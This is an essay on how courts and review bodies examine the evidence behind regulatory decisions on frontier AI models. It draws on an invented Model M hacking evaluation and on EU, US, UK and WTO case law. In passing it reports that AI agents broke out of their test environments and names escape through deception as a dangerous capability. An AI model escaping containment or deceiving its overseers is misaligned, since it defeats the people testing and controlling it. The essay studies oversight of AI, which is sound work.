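# Procedural review of the evidence behind regulatory decisions on frontier AI risk

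## What it means to review the evidence behind a risk decision

A public authority uses evidence to decide whether a product is safe enough to sell, and another body may later have to review that decision. In a procedural review, that body examines how the authority got from its evidence to its decision, without substituting its own judgement. The reviewers don't repeat experiments, but they read the evidence the authority had, look for anything it left out and ask whether its conclusion follows. Courts have long handled disputes over medicines and chemicals in roughly this way, and regulators now make comparable decisions about the most capable AI systems.

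### Models, evaluations and the decisions that rest on them

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, define the class similarly, by comparison with the most advanced existing systems. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, had put more emphasis on danger, defining frontier models as highly capable foundation models (models that learn from broad data and that people can adapt to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely. They chose "could" deliberately, because a regulator has to pick which models to examine before anyone knows whether they are dangerous. They also concede that their wording is too loose for a statute.

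Examples of dangerous capabilities include helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, attacking computer systems on a catastrophic scale and escaping human control through deception. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do such things or help a person do them. Testers can't let a model attack a real hospital, so they give it a task that stands in for the harmful act, such as breaking into a practice network, and score its attempts. The score shows only how the model did on that task, so someone still has to argue what it implies about the model's capabilities in the real world.

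That argument leads to a risk judgement, a conclusion about how likely and how severe harm from the model is. The regulator then decides what to do. Two regulators can agree on the risk and still decide differently, because one accepts more risk for the sake of the benefits.

The most obvious decision is whether to release a model. Anderljung and colleagues want risk assessments to determine this, with outcomes ranging from unrestricted release, to release with safeguards, to no release. They also want developers to repeat the assessment when significant new information emerges. *Certified Safe* (2024) goes further and proposes requiring a regulator's approval before release. It describes approval regulation as a system in which a firm may not market a product until a regulator has accepted experiments that demonstrate its safety. This is how the US Food and Drug Administration regulates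 drugs and the Federal Aviation Administration regulates types of aircraft.

The United States has not adopted this for AI, at least on paper. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order disclaims any mandatory licensing, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, but the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, proposed legislation that would include independent safety testing and let the government block models it deems unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

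Authorities can also act on a model that is already in use. A US government order in June 2026 took two leading models offline for 18 days, according to Rasser (2026) in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. Under the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, the European Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers it new for the Commission to mention recall publicly in response to specific incidents.

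Some of these measures are tied to evidence more explicitly than others. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93* allows the Commission to ask a provider (roughly, the company that develops the model) to reduce a risk where an evaluation has "given rise to serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk". Systemic risk, in the definition that artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, is a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market and could spread at scale. The article lists restriction, withdrawal and recall in a separate item that doesn't mention an evaluation. Its only condition for those measures is the general one that the request be "necessary and appropriate". Someone reviewing a request for mitigation therefore knows to ask for the evaluation, but someone reviewing a recall may first have to find out what evidence the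 Commission relied on. A court might well expect at least as much support for the harsher measure, but the article doesn't explicitly require it.

Fines depend less directly on evaluations. A fine punishes a breach of duty, and Schuett and colleagues note that providers of models with systemic risk have a duty to carry out evaluations. A company could therefore be fined for not running a test, whatever the test would have found.

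### Who checks whom

Evidence is reviewed at two levels, and at the lower one a regulator checks a developer's evidence. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the EU's AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. In November it sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, after AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) had broken out of their test environments. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, explains that the companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which of them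 had occurred in Europe. The AI Office could identify these gaps in its information without rerunning any tests.

Outside experts can do part of this work. A recital of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, states that independent experts may carry out evaluations on the AI Office's behalf. Some experts also examine developers without a regulator's mandate. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that METR, which evaluates AI models, saw non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its Frontier Risk Report and could publish without the companies' approval.

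At the upper level, a court, an appeal body or a panel of experts checks the regulator. A developer may contest a recall, or a group of citizens may contest a permission, if the law lets them bring a case. According to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a US licensing agency would have to support its criteria for evaluating models with evidence, apply them consistently, and have a reasonable basis for finding that a model has failed. This kind of review cannot work if nobody outside the agency can read the criteria. In October 2026 the US framework for frontier models was still unpublished, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed which models it covers as an open question.

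The two levels can fail together. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, and that they are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. If so, a regulator will often check a developer's work without redoing it. If a court then reviews only the regulator's procedure, no one outside the company has measured anything, and an error in the developer's test logs could pass through both levels.

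### Procedural review and merits review

In a merits review, the reviewer decides the question afresh. Abyssinia Law, a legal information site, gives the usual test as whether the decision is "correct and preferable", and adds that the reviewing body may replace one that is not. Judicial review, by contrast, is a court challenge to the way in which a public body made its decision, according to an explanatory page titled *Judicial review* in the UK Government Web Archive. The judge normally does not rule on whether the conclusion was right. A court that finds a flaw can send the matter back to the original decision-maker, as the Queensland Law Handbook explains, but it can't make the new decision itself.

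A reviewer can find that a decision was badly reached without calling the decision itself wrong, as a drug disaster shows. In 1937 the control laboratory of S.E. Massengill, an American drug company, cleared a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance. According to *Certified Safe*, the company then shipped 633 crates, and more than 100 people died. After doctors reported deaths, a laboratory of the American Medical Association became the first to test the liquid for toxicity and found diethylene glycol, a deadly compound used as antifreeze.

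Suppose a reviewer sees the company's file on the day of the clearance. The reviewer has no laboratory and doesn't know what is in the bottle, so can't say that the drug is poisonous. But none of the three tests in the file bears on whether the liquid is safe to swallow, and that is enough to send the decision back. This finding would have been correct even if the liquid had been harmless. In that case, the company could have run a toxicity test, got a clean result and cleared the same drug again.

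That last possibility is the standard complaint against procedural review. According to the archived British page, a public body may be able to make the same decision again, so long as it does so lawfully, and a winner in court may feel that the victory was empty. Sometimes it is, because a regulator that merely writes a better explanation for what it had already decided has lost little more than time. In the sulfanilamide case, though, fixing the procedure would have meant running the missing test, which would have changed the outcome. The value of a procedural review depends a good deal on whether it leads to new evidence or just a better explanation.

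It is also unclear whether procedure can be separated from merits at all. *Judicial Review and Merits Review* quotes the Australian judge Gerard Brennan, who left the merits of a decision to the authority, but only "to the extent that they can be distinguished from legality". It also points out that courts inevitably look at some of the facts. Cane goes further in *Merits Review and Judicial Review*, suggesting that merits review can plausibly be described as judicial review in disguise.

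The sulfanilamide file partly supports the sceptics. The imagined reviewer had to know that medicines can be toxic to notice the gap. That is common knowledge, but far fewer people know what a good test of an AI model's hacking skill looks like, so a reviewer of AI decisions needs some technical knowledge just to see that something is missing. The distinction still holds for what the reviewer may do with that knowledge. They may question the decision and send it back, but they may not make it themselves.

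### Validity, soundness and Model M

Logicians distinguish between valid and sound arguments. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are true. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. Suppose an engineer reasons that every bridge of a certain type can carry 40 tonnes, that the bridge outside town is of this type, and that it can therefore carry 40 tonnes. This argument is valid. But if rust has left any bridge of this type too weak to carry 40 tonnes, the first premise is false, so the argument is unsound and the bridge outside town may collapse under that load.

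In an invented case, a developer wanted to release Model M, a frontier AI model, in a country whose regulator had to approve such releases. The regulator mainly worried that the model could break into an organisation's computer network. The developer's testers had it attack a simulated network 30 times, and it failed every time. The regulator read their report, concluded that Model M could not carry out such an attack, and allowed the release.

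Written out in full, the reasoning needs three premises:

1. Model M failed the simulated network attack in all of 30 attempts.
2. A model that fails this test 30 times out of 30 cannot carry out a real network attack.
3. A model that cannot carry out a real network attack is safe enough to release.

Together, the three premises imply that Model M is safe enough to release, but the test report supports only the first. If the regulator gave only that premise as its reason, its argument was invalid. Adding the other two makes the argument valid, and the question is then whether they are true. Premise 3 looks weak, because a model that is poor at hacking might still help someone make a pathogen. Adding premises can make any argument valid, so a reviewer gains little from a verdict of "valid" or "invalid" alone. It is more useful to identify the unstated premises and ask what evidence the regulator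 had for each. Developers sometimes do this themselves in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a stated use.

Strict validity is also more than test evidence can usually deliver. Thirty failures don't prove that a thirty-first attempt would fail. For a regulator's reasoning the workable standard is looser: an inference is valid if the evidence, supposing it is true, supports the conclusion to the degree claimed. "Model M cannot attack a network" claims a great deal. "Model M did not succeed under these test conditions" claims much less and may be all that the regulator is entitled to. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) has a name for this repair, "right-scaling the claim", which means weakening a conclusion until the accessible evidence can carry it. (People who design tests use "validity" in another sense,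 for whether a test supports the interpretation that its users put on it. That question matters too, and in Model M's case it sits inside premise 2.)

Soundness is harder for a procedural reviewer to check. Premise 1 is true only if the testers made 30 attempts and scored them properly. The reviewer can ask whether the regulator had the logs and read them, but won't run new attempts. The reviewer can therefore examine the inference directly, but can check the premises only through the documents that support them.

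### Four questions for the regulator's decision

The record is all the evidence, advice and reasoning that the regulator had when it decided. For Model M, it might contain full logs of the 30 attempts or only a single line with the score. A reviewer who sees only the score can't tell whether the model came close to succeeding.

The reviewer then has to ask what is missing from the file, and omissions are hard to interpret. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a survey of 12 companies' published safety policies, found that 9 of them monitor only two to four kinds of risk, and that most do not explain why they prioritized some risks or left others out. If Model M's file covers only hacking, the regulator may have had a good reason to leave out biological weapons, or may never have considered them. The evidence on hacking could also be incomplete, if the developer ran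 a second attack test in which the model succeeded and did not submit the result.

To check whether the conclusion follows, the reviewer takes the file as it is and asks whether 30 failures show that the model cannot do the task, and whether that inability would make the model safe enough to release.

Model M may have failed the test tasks because it lacks the skill, or because the testers gave it poor tools and too little time. If the evidence on file fits both explanations, the evaluation is inconclusive. Such results are unlikely to be rare. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the evidence on frontier risks as robust for some, including cybersecurity vulnerabilities, but dependent on modelling, laboratory studies and theory for others. The regulator must still decide, since delay keeps the model off the market just as a refusal would. *Validity, Reliability, and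 Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) offers three options when evidence falls short: obtain better evidence, narrow the use, or withhold reliance. The regulator could order longer attempts with better tools, or let only a small group of vetted customers use Model M in the meantime. A reviewer should not choose between these options, but can check whether the regulator recognised that the test was inconclusive and what reason it gave for going ahead.

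## How courts test the evidence behind science-based decisions

Judges who hear a challenge to a drug ban or a pollution limit usually know less about the science than the regulator does. Courts therefore follow a standard of review, a rule that fixes how closely they may examine a decision. The EU, the United States, the United Kingdom and the World Trade Organization developed their standards in disputes over products such as microscopes, seat belts, beef and white pigment. None of these cases concerned AI, but if a company contested the recall of its model in the EU, both the company and the Commission defending the recall would have to argue from the same precedents.

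### The EU's duty to examine everything relevant

In the EU, companies usually bring such challenges before the General Court, known until 2009 as the Court of First Instance. The losing side can appeal to the Court of Justice, often called the European Court of Justice, but only on points of law. Both courts annul a regulator's technical judgement only if the regulator misused its powers, clearly overstepped them or made a manifest error of assessment, meaning that its evidence cannot support the judgement.

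Germany's Federal Finance Court doubted that this was enough, and it put the question to the European Court of Justice in a dispute over a microscope. Around 1980 Munich's technical university imported a scanning electron microscope from Japan. European law waived customs duty on scientific instruments unless a European firm made one of equivalent scientific value. The customs office first waived the duty, then demanded DM 31,110. The Commission backed the customs office because its expert group had advised that a Philips microscope was equivalent. In *Technische Universität München v Hauptzollamt München-Mitte* (1991), the European Court of Justice declared the Commission's decision invalid.

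The Court agreed that the Commission needed discretion on such a technical question, but reasoned that discretion makes fair procedure more important, because judges can't otherwise verify that the facts behind the decision existed. An authority must therefore examine all the relevant aspects of a case carefully and impartially, let the person concerned state their views, and give adequate reasons.

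The Commission had done none of this. Neither the minutes nor the hearing showed that the experts knew the fields in which the university planned to use the microscope, such as chemistry and biology, or had consulted anyone who did. The Commission admitted that it always followed the group's opinion because it had no other information about the instruments. The university knew best what its research required, but it had no opportunity to explain this to the experts or comment on the information in front of them. The Commission had also copied its reasons from an earlier decision.

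The Court could fault the choice of experts just by comparing what they knew with what the university wanted to do, without saying whether the two microscopes were equivalent. For Model M, a court could similarly ask whether anyone who advised the regulator had experience of breaking into computer networks.

An authority that has consulted the right experts may still want to overrule them. In 1998 the Council, which represents the EU's member governments, banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. It feared that bacteria resistant to the drug would spread from animals to people. The EU's scientific committee had advised that the drug posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had already banned it. The manufacturer sued, and in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002) the Court of First Instance upheld the ban.

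The judges accepted that politicians may depart from scientific advice, since they answer to voters and the scientists don't. But an authority that does so has to explain why, and its reasons must be at least as scientific as the opinion that it rejects. It also needs a risk assessment that is as thorough as the circumstances allow. It may act before anyone has proved the harm, a point that returns with precautionary measures, but it may not act on a purely hypothetical risk. So a regulator could release Model M against its evaluators' advice, but only if it answered their argument on the evidence. Pointing to the economic benefits of the model wouldn't refute a finding that it can attack a network. (The regulator could accept the finding and decide that the benefits outweigh the risk, which would be a different kind of decision and need different reasons.)

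### Accurate, complete and able to support the conclusion

The EU courts gave their fullest statement of what they require of evidence in a merger case. Tetra Laval, which dominated the market for cartons that keep drinks sterile, wanted to buy Sidel, a maker of machines for plastic bottles. The Commission prohibited the merger because it predicted that the new company would use its dominance in cartons to pressure customers into buying Sidel's machines, through tied sales, price wars and loyalty rebates. The Court of First Instance annulled the prohibition in 2002, and the Court of Justice dismissed the Commission's appeal in 2005 (*Judgments of the Court of Justice in Cases C-12/03 P*).

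In its judgment, *Commission of the European Communities v Tetra Laval BV* (2005), the European Court of Justice held that the Commission's discretion on economic questions doesn't stop judges from reviewing how it reads economic evidence. They must establish:

- whether the evidence is "factually accurate, reliable and consistent"
- whether it contains all the information needed to assess a complex situation
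- whether it is capable of substantiating the conclusions that the authority drew from it

The Commission argued that bottling machines for sensitive drinks such as juice were specialised products with a market of their own. As evidence, it cited a Sidel machine for carbonated drinks that a juice producer could not use. The Court of First Instance accepted this fact but held that it was far from proving the Commission's point, because a machine could be tailored to one buyer's wishes and still be basically generic. The Commission had itself conceded that most of the machines were generic. Judges don't need to be economists to see that accurate evidence about one machine does not prove a conclusion about a whole class.

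The Commission was also making a forecast, as a regulator would be when judging an AI model's future misuse. The European Court of Justice said the quality of the evidence was especially important because the chains of cause and effect in such a merger are "dimly discernible, uncertain and difficult to establish". It asked the Commission to show that the development it feared was plausible, a much lower standard than proving that it would happen.

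The Court also limited how much an authority has to consider. The Commission had to weigh the merged company's incentives to behave badly against anything that might reduce them, including the chance that the behaviour would be illegal. It didn't have to estimate, for each merger, how likely every national authority was to detect the behaviour and how large the fines would be. The Court considered such estimates too speculative to be useful. "All the information" in the second item of the list is therefore narrower than it sounds. A regulator that restricted Model M would presumably have to consider that hacking is a crime, but wouldn't have to estimate the conviction rate in every country where the model was on sale.

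### Titanium dioxide and the density of a particle

On 1 August 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on how far judges may examine scientists' calculations, in a case about titanium dioxide, a white pigment used in paints, medicines, food and toys. In 2016 the French agency for health and safety proposed that the EU classify it as a presumed cause of cancer when inhaled. The risk assessment committee of the European Chemicals Agency preferred a weaker category, "suspected". The Commission followed the committee and applied the label to powders in which at least 1% of the material consists of particles no wider than 10 micrometres. Manufacturers and users of the pigment challenged the classification in the General Court, which set out this history in *CWS Powder Coatings GmbH v European Commission* (2022).

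The committee had relied mainly on one experiment, the Heinrich study, in which animals that breathed in titanium dioxide developed lung tumours. The companies argued that the tumours might have come from the quantity of dust. Too much dust stops a lung from clearing itself, and the resulting inflammation can lead to cancer. If the animals' lungs were overloaded beyond a certain point, the study was not a reliable guide to the danger of titanium dioxide.

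To find out, the committee had to estimate how much space the dust took up in the lungs. It used the Morrow calculation, which requires the density of the particles because volume is mass divided by density. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lung contains 8 milligrams of dust. If a cubic millimetre of dust weighs 4 milligrams, the dust fills 2 cubic millimetres. But very small particles of titanium dioxide tend to form clumps with gaps in them. If a cubic millimetre of clumped dust weighs only 2 milligrams, the same 8 milligrams fill 4 cubic millimetres, which is twice as much space.

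The committee used the standard density of single particles. With that value the overload looked acceptable, so the committee treated the study as reliable. In 2022 the General Court found that the committee should not have assumed the standard value when the particles clump, and that the study was therefore not reliable enough to support the label. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *The General Court annuls the Commission Delegated Regulation of 2019* (2022) describes this as a manifest error by the Commission, although the committee made the calculation. The law firm ALTIUS explains in *Titanium dioxide* that the Commission committed the same error by relying on the committee's opinion. A regulator that adopts an outside evaluator's report on an AI model would likewise adopt any mistakes in it.

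France and the Commission appealed and lost. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification* (2025), the General Court had gone too far in deciding for itself whether the density value was appropriate, since that required a scientific assessment. But the Court of Justice upheld the annulment because the General Court had rightly found that the committee failed to take all the relevant factors into account. Bergeson and Hutton (2025), in *European Court of Justice Upholds Decision Annulling Harmonized Classification and Labeling*, quote the sentence of the judgment that distinguishes the choice of the density value from the failure to consider every relevant factor in calculating the overload.

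The judges found no sign in the committee's opinion that it had considered clumping when it chose the standard value for density. A court defers to an expert judgement, but the judges could not find one on this point, which was the one that mattered. If the committee had written that the particles clump, that the effect on density in a living lung is uncertain, and that it would use the standard value for certain stated reasons, the judges would have had to accept the choice, even if they would have chosen differently.

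Tamara Ćapeta, the Advocate General in the case (whose advice does not bind the Court), read the opinion differently. She thought the committee had known about clumping and had decided to use the standard value anyway. Kila (2025), in *Titanium Dioxide*, reports that Ćapeta conceded the committee hadn't clearly explained why, but didn't think this proved it had ignored the issue. If it had considered the issue, she would have let its choice stand unless the value was "scientifically impossible".

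The Court required the authorities to show that they had actually exercised their discretion, even where the science was uncertain. For regulators who write their files with a court in mind, I think this is the most practical lesson of the case. They lose if the file leaves out a factor that matters, even if someone had thought about it at the time.

France and the Commission also objected to the General Court calling one study decisive, because EU law required the committee to weigh all the evidence together. The Court replied that weighing evidence allows some of it to count for more. It found from the committee's own wording that the Morrow calculation had been decisive for accepting the study. A regulator with a dozen evaluations of a model therefore can't make up for a flawed one by citing the other eleven if its own reasoning depends on the flawed one.

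Judges need some science to apply the Court's distinction between choosing a value and considering a factor. To call clumping relevant, they must already believe that clumps are less dense and that density affects the overload. But they needed to know much less than the committee did. They had to see that clumping could change the result, which takes a few lines of arithmetic, while the committee had to work out the density of the dust inside a lung.

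Suppose Model M's testers had stopped each attack on the simulated network after one hour. Under the Court's approach, a judge could not rule that ten hours would have been the right limit, but could annul the approval if nothing in the file showed that the regulator had asked whether more time would have changed the result.

EU judges uphold some of the scientific decisions they review. Three weeks before the titanium dioxide ruling, the General Court upheld the Chemicals Agency's decision to identify melamine as a substance of very high concern, according to Agence Europe's *EU General Court confirms ECHA's decision identifying melamine*.

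### Minority science at the World Trade Organization

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) may restrict imports to protect health, but they normally have to base the restriction on a risk assessment. The European Community had long banned beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, and the United States and Canada had imposed retaliatory duties. The Community then produced new studies and argued that they justified the ban and that the duties should therefore end. A WTO panel consulted scientists, found the Community's risk assessment inadequate and ruled against it.

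The Appellate Body, which heard appeals from panels until it lost its quorum in 2019, reversed this in *United States – Continued Suspension* (2008). In its view the panel had acted as if its job were to decide which scientists were right. The Appellate Body set out what a panel should do instead:

1. Identify the scientific basis on which the government adopted the measure.
2. Verify that this basis comes from a respected and qualified source and is rigorous enough to count as legitimate science.
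3. Assess whether the government's reasoning is objective and coherent, so that the evidence sufficiently supports its conclusions.
4. Determine whether the results of the risk assessment sufficiently warrant the measure.

A regulator may lawfully rely on a minority scientific view, so a review panel that polls five experts and adopts the majority's view gets the law wrong, even if the majority is right about the science. This matters for frontier AI because qualified people disagree about how much a failed test proves, and a regulator might side with the minority. The reviewer would then have to ask whether the minority's work is competent and whether the regulator's conclusion follows from it. The last step is to check whether the evidence justifies the specific measure. Good evidence that a model can help with hacking might support restricting who can use it, but not necessarily withdrawing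 it everywhere.

The Appellate Body also objected to two of the panel's scientists because they had taken part in the international assessments that the Community's new studies contradicted. The panel had, in effect, asked them to judge criticism of their own work. The pool of people who can evaluate frontier models is also small, and many of them have worked for or with a developer, so a reviewer who needs technical advice would easily run into the same problem.

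The case never produced a verdict on the hormones. The Appellate Body could not complete the analysis with the facts it had, so it told the parties to start a new proceeding.

### Hard looks and deference in the United States

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, American courts set aside an agency's action if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The leading case on what this means for evidence is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). In 1977 the US Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to install either airbags or seat belts that fasten automatically. Its road safety agency cancelled the order in 1981, under a new administration. By then carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of cars, mostly belts that owners could permanently detach, and the agency said it could no longer be confident that the rule would make people safer. Insurance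 companies sued, and the Supreme Court sided with them.

All nine justices agreed that the agency had ignored an obvious alternative. It could have required airbags if detachable belts were the problem, but its explanation did not discuss that option. Under the Court's standard, which lawyers call hard-look review, an agency must examine the relevant data and explain how its choice connects with the facts it found. It acts arbitrarily if it "entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem", relies on factors that Congress did not intend, explains itself in a way that contradicts the evidence, or reaches a result too implausible to attribute to expertise. Its lawyers cannot defend the decision in court with reasons that the agency did not give at the time.

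Five of the justices also rejected the agency's reasoning about belts. The agency had doubted the benefit of detachable automatic belts because no study showed that people would use them more than ordinary ones. The majority pointed out that a person has to fasten an ordinary belt on every trip, while an automatic belt keeps working until someone detaches it, so the 20% to 50% of motorists who wore belts at least sometimes would probably wear them more often. The agency could regulate under uncertainty or decline to, but it couldn't justify its decision just by citing "substantial uncertainty". The other four justices would have accepted its explanation on this point. The split suggests that judges find it easier to agree that an agency failed to address a topic than that it drew a bad inference.

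Eighteen days earlier, the same Court had been much more lenient in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), a case about nuclear waste. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanent storage would release no long-lived radioactive waste into the environment. No permanent store existed, and the Commission admitted that the assumption was uncertain. A lower court struck the rule down, but the Supreme Court unanimously restored it, reasoning that the Commission was making predictions "at the frontiers of science", where judges should generally be most deferential.

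The two cases are compatible, but only just. The nuclear regulator had discussed the uncertainty openly. It used the zero figure only to compare the environmental effects of power plants, and it had offset that figure with pessimistic assumptions elsewhere in the same table. The road safety agency didn't discuss a workable alternative that it already knew about. But a judge can still quote *State Farm* to strike down a scientific decision or *Baltimore Gas* to uphold it, depending on the outcome they want. A US agency that judged a frontier model would be working at the frontiers of science by almost any definition, so it could expect deference if it discussed the uncertainty in its file.

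In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* (1984), under which judges had accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if the reading was reasonable. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. They still review an agency's findings of fact and policy choices deferentially, as the Court said the Administrative Procedure Act requires.

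If a US law let an agency block any model posing "a severe risk to public safety", a court applying *Loper Bright* would decide for itself whether "severe risk" covers a model that merely speeds up an expert hacker. It would still defer to the agency on whether a particular model does so. In practice, the agency's evaluation would probably address both questions at once, and the parties would dispute which of its conclusions were legal interpretations and which were factual findings.

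*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), by contrast, favoured more deference to agencies. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of a basin in Utah, after preparing an environmental report of more than 3,600 pages. A lower court faulted the report for saying too little about the extra drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that courts should give agencies substantial deference on how detailed such a report should be and which effects it should cover, as long as their choices are reasonable. He also complained that overly intrusive review had delayed projects and driven up their cost.

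*Seven County* concerned a statute that requires agencies to study environmental effects but doesn't tell them what to decide. Lower courts may or may not extend its language to safety decisions under other laws. The ruling upheld a long study of a railway that didn't cover the refineries, but it didn't overrule *State Farm*, so an agency that fails to consider airbags at all would still lose. Many decisions could fall between those two cases. Congress can also exempt decisions from most of this review, as it has for export controls, which matters for the order against Anthropic's models.

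### Asking the right question in the United Kingdom

British judges have traditionally intervened only if a decision was so unreasonable that no reasonable authority could have made it. *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside* (1976) added something closer to a test of evidence. Tameside's newly elected council had dropped its predecessor's plan to end selection by ability in local secondary schools. The education secretary ordered the council to carry out the plan, which the law let him do if he was satisfied that it was acting unreasonably.

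The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that the minister's order was unlawful because he had no adequate grounds for finding that the council was being unreasonable, rather than pursuing a policy he disliked. Lord Diplock wrote that the court had to decide whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to find the information that would answer it. Lawyers still call this obligation the *Tameside* duty.

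The British duty of inquiry is weaker than the EU's duty to examine all relevant aspects. Under later British judgments, the authority decides how much to investigate, and courts intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries it made. A court might therefore excuse a regulator that had a sensible reason for skipping a second test of Model M, but not one that never asked what the first test had measured.

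In 2019 the Court of Appeal applied these ideas to a prediction about misuse. British policy forbade exporting weapons if there was a clear risk that the buyer might use them in a serious violation of international humanitarian law. The government kept licensing sales to Saudi Arabia, which was leading a bombing campaign in Yemen. It had followed reports of unlawful strikes and talked to Saudi officials about their targeting, but it had not tried to determine whether any past strike had broken the law.

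In *Campaign Against Arms Trade v Secretary of State for International Trade* (2019), the court held that the government had acted irrationally, and therefore unlawfully, by licensing arms exports to Saudi Arabia without assessing whether past airstrikes in Yemen had broken international humanitarian law. Past violations would not have settled whether there was a future risk, but the government could not sensibly assess that risk without asking whether there was a pattern. The government argued that it often lacked the information to judge a particular strike, but the court answered that it could have reached a view on at least some of them.

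I think this case is the closest here to a decision about a deployed AI model. A regulator predicting whether a company's agents will break out of their test environments again will have reports of earlier incidents, some from the company and some from the press. Under the Court of Appeal's reasoning, the regulator cannot base its prediction on those reports and its talks with the company without saying what it believes happened.

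### What the judges can order

A court that finds a flaw has a limited choice of remedies. None of the bodies in the table will normally make the scientific decision itself.

| Reviewer | Usual order against a flawed decision |
| --- | --- |
| EU courts | Annul the measure; if a national court asked about its validity, declare it invalid and leave the rest of the case to that court |
| WTO panels and Appellate Body | Recommend that the government bring its measure into line with the treaty; if it fails to, the WTO can authorise trade retaliation |
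| US federal courts | Set the action aside and send it back to the agency, or send it back while leaving it in force |
| UK courts | Quash the decision, declare it unlawful or order the authority to decide again |

The authority can then decide again. What happens next varies a lot, but defeat in court changed the outcome in both Tetra Laval and *State Farm*. The Commission resumed its examination of the Tetra Laval merger and cleared it in January 2003, subject to commitments (European Commission, 2004). Its appeal against the court's judgment failed two years later. After *State Farm*, the US government issued a new rule in 1984 that brought airbags and automatic belts into American cars.

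The arms case went differently. The campaigners had forced the government to answer the question it had avoided, but after reassessing the strikes, the government concluded in 2020 that any violations had been isolated incidents and started to issue licences again. A second legal challenge failed in 2023.

Courts sometimes try to avoid making a regulator redo a decision that would come out the same. In *Seven County*, the Supreme Court said that a gap in a report need not undo an approval unless there is some reason to think the agency would decide differently after filling it. In England and Wales, judges must by statute refuse a remedy if the outcome would very probably have been much the same without the error. These rules save time, but they lead judges to consider the merits. A judge applying one to Model M would have to predict what the regulator would have done with the missing evidence,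 which is hard without forming a view on how dangerous the model is.

The EU's remedies can also arrive late. The Commission adopted the titanium dioxide label in October 2019, the General Court annulled it in November 2022, and the appeal ended in August 2025. Appeals don't normally suspend the General Court's judgments, but the annulment of a regulation takes effect only once any appeal has failed, so the label stayed in force throughout. An AI model almost certainly won't still be on sale after six years, so a developer would care most about interim relief, where a judge suspends the measure until the court has decided. To get it in the EU, the developer would have to show that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm, and judges often take the view that lost revenue can be compensated later. The courts can rule faster, as when the Court of First Instance ruled for Tetra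 Laval less than nine months after the Commission had ordered it to sell its stake in Sidel.

Fines are the main exception. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase a fine on the provider of a general-purpose model. The judges may therefore replace the Commission's figure with their own, but they couldn't substitute their own decision on whether to recall the model.

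### Are judges becoming super-experts?

Some EU lawyers think judges already review scientific evidence too closely. Weimer and Morvillo, in *Out of balance*, criticise the General Court's titanium dioxide judgment for going beyond the limited review allowed for technical decisions. They see it as part of a wider trend since *Pfizer*, warn that the court "is not a super-expert" and want it to return to a more deferential approach. The Court of Justice later partly agreed, holding that the density value was not for the General Court to decide. But it still upheld the annulment of the label, which limited what regulators gained from the correction.

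Intrusive review may also change how regulators behave before anyone sues them. An agency that expects judges to search its file for gaps will write longer files and make fewer decisions. Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst argued in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990) that court defeats helped push the American road safety agency away from setting standards for new cars and towards recalling defective ones, which was easier to defend in court. If AI regulators reacted the same way, they might avoid general safety requirements and wait for incidents. That would be a serious problem, because AI testing is meant to find dangers before they cause harm.

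Kila, a lawyer at the commercial firm Fieldfisher who welcomes the ruling as a win for industry, makes the case for closer review. She argues that under the Advocate General's approach, courts would check only superficially whether an authority had followed its procedure. The authority could admit that its explanation was insufficient and still win, as long as its choice wasn't scientifically impossible. She has a point, because in a young science almost nothing can be shown to be impossible. If judges had applied that standard in the seat belt case, the American agency could have cancelled its rule without discussing airbags.

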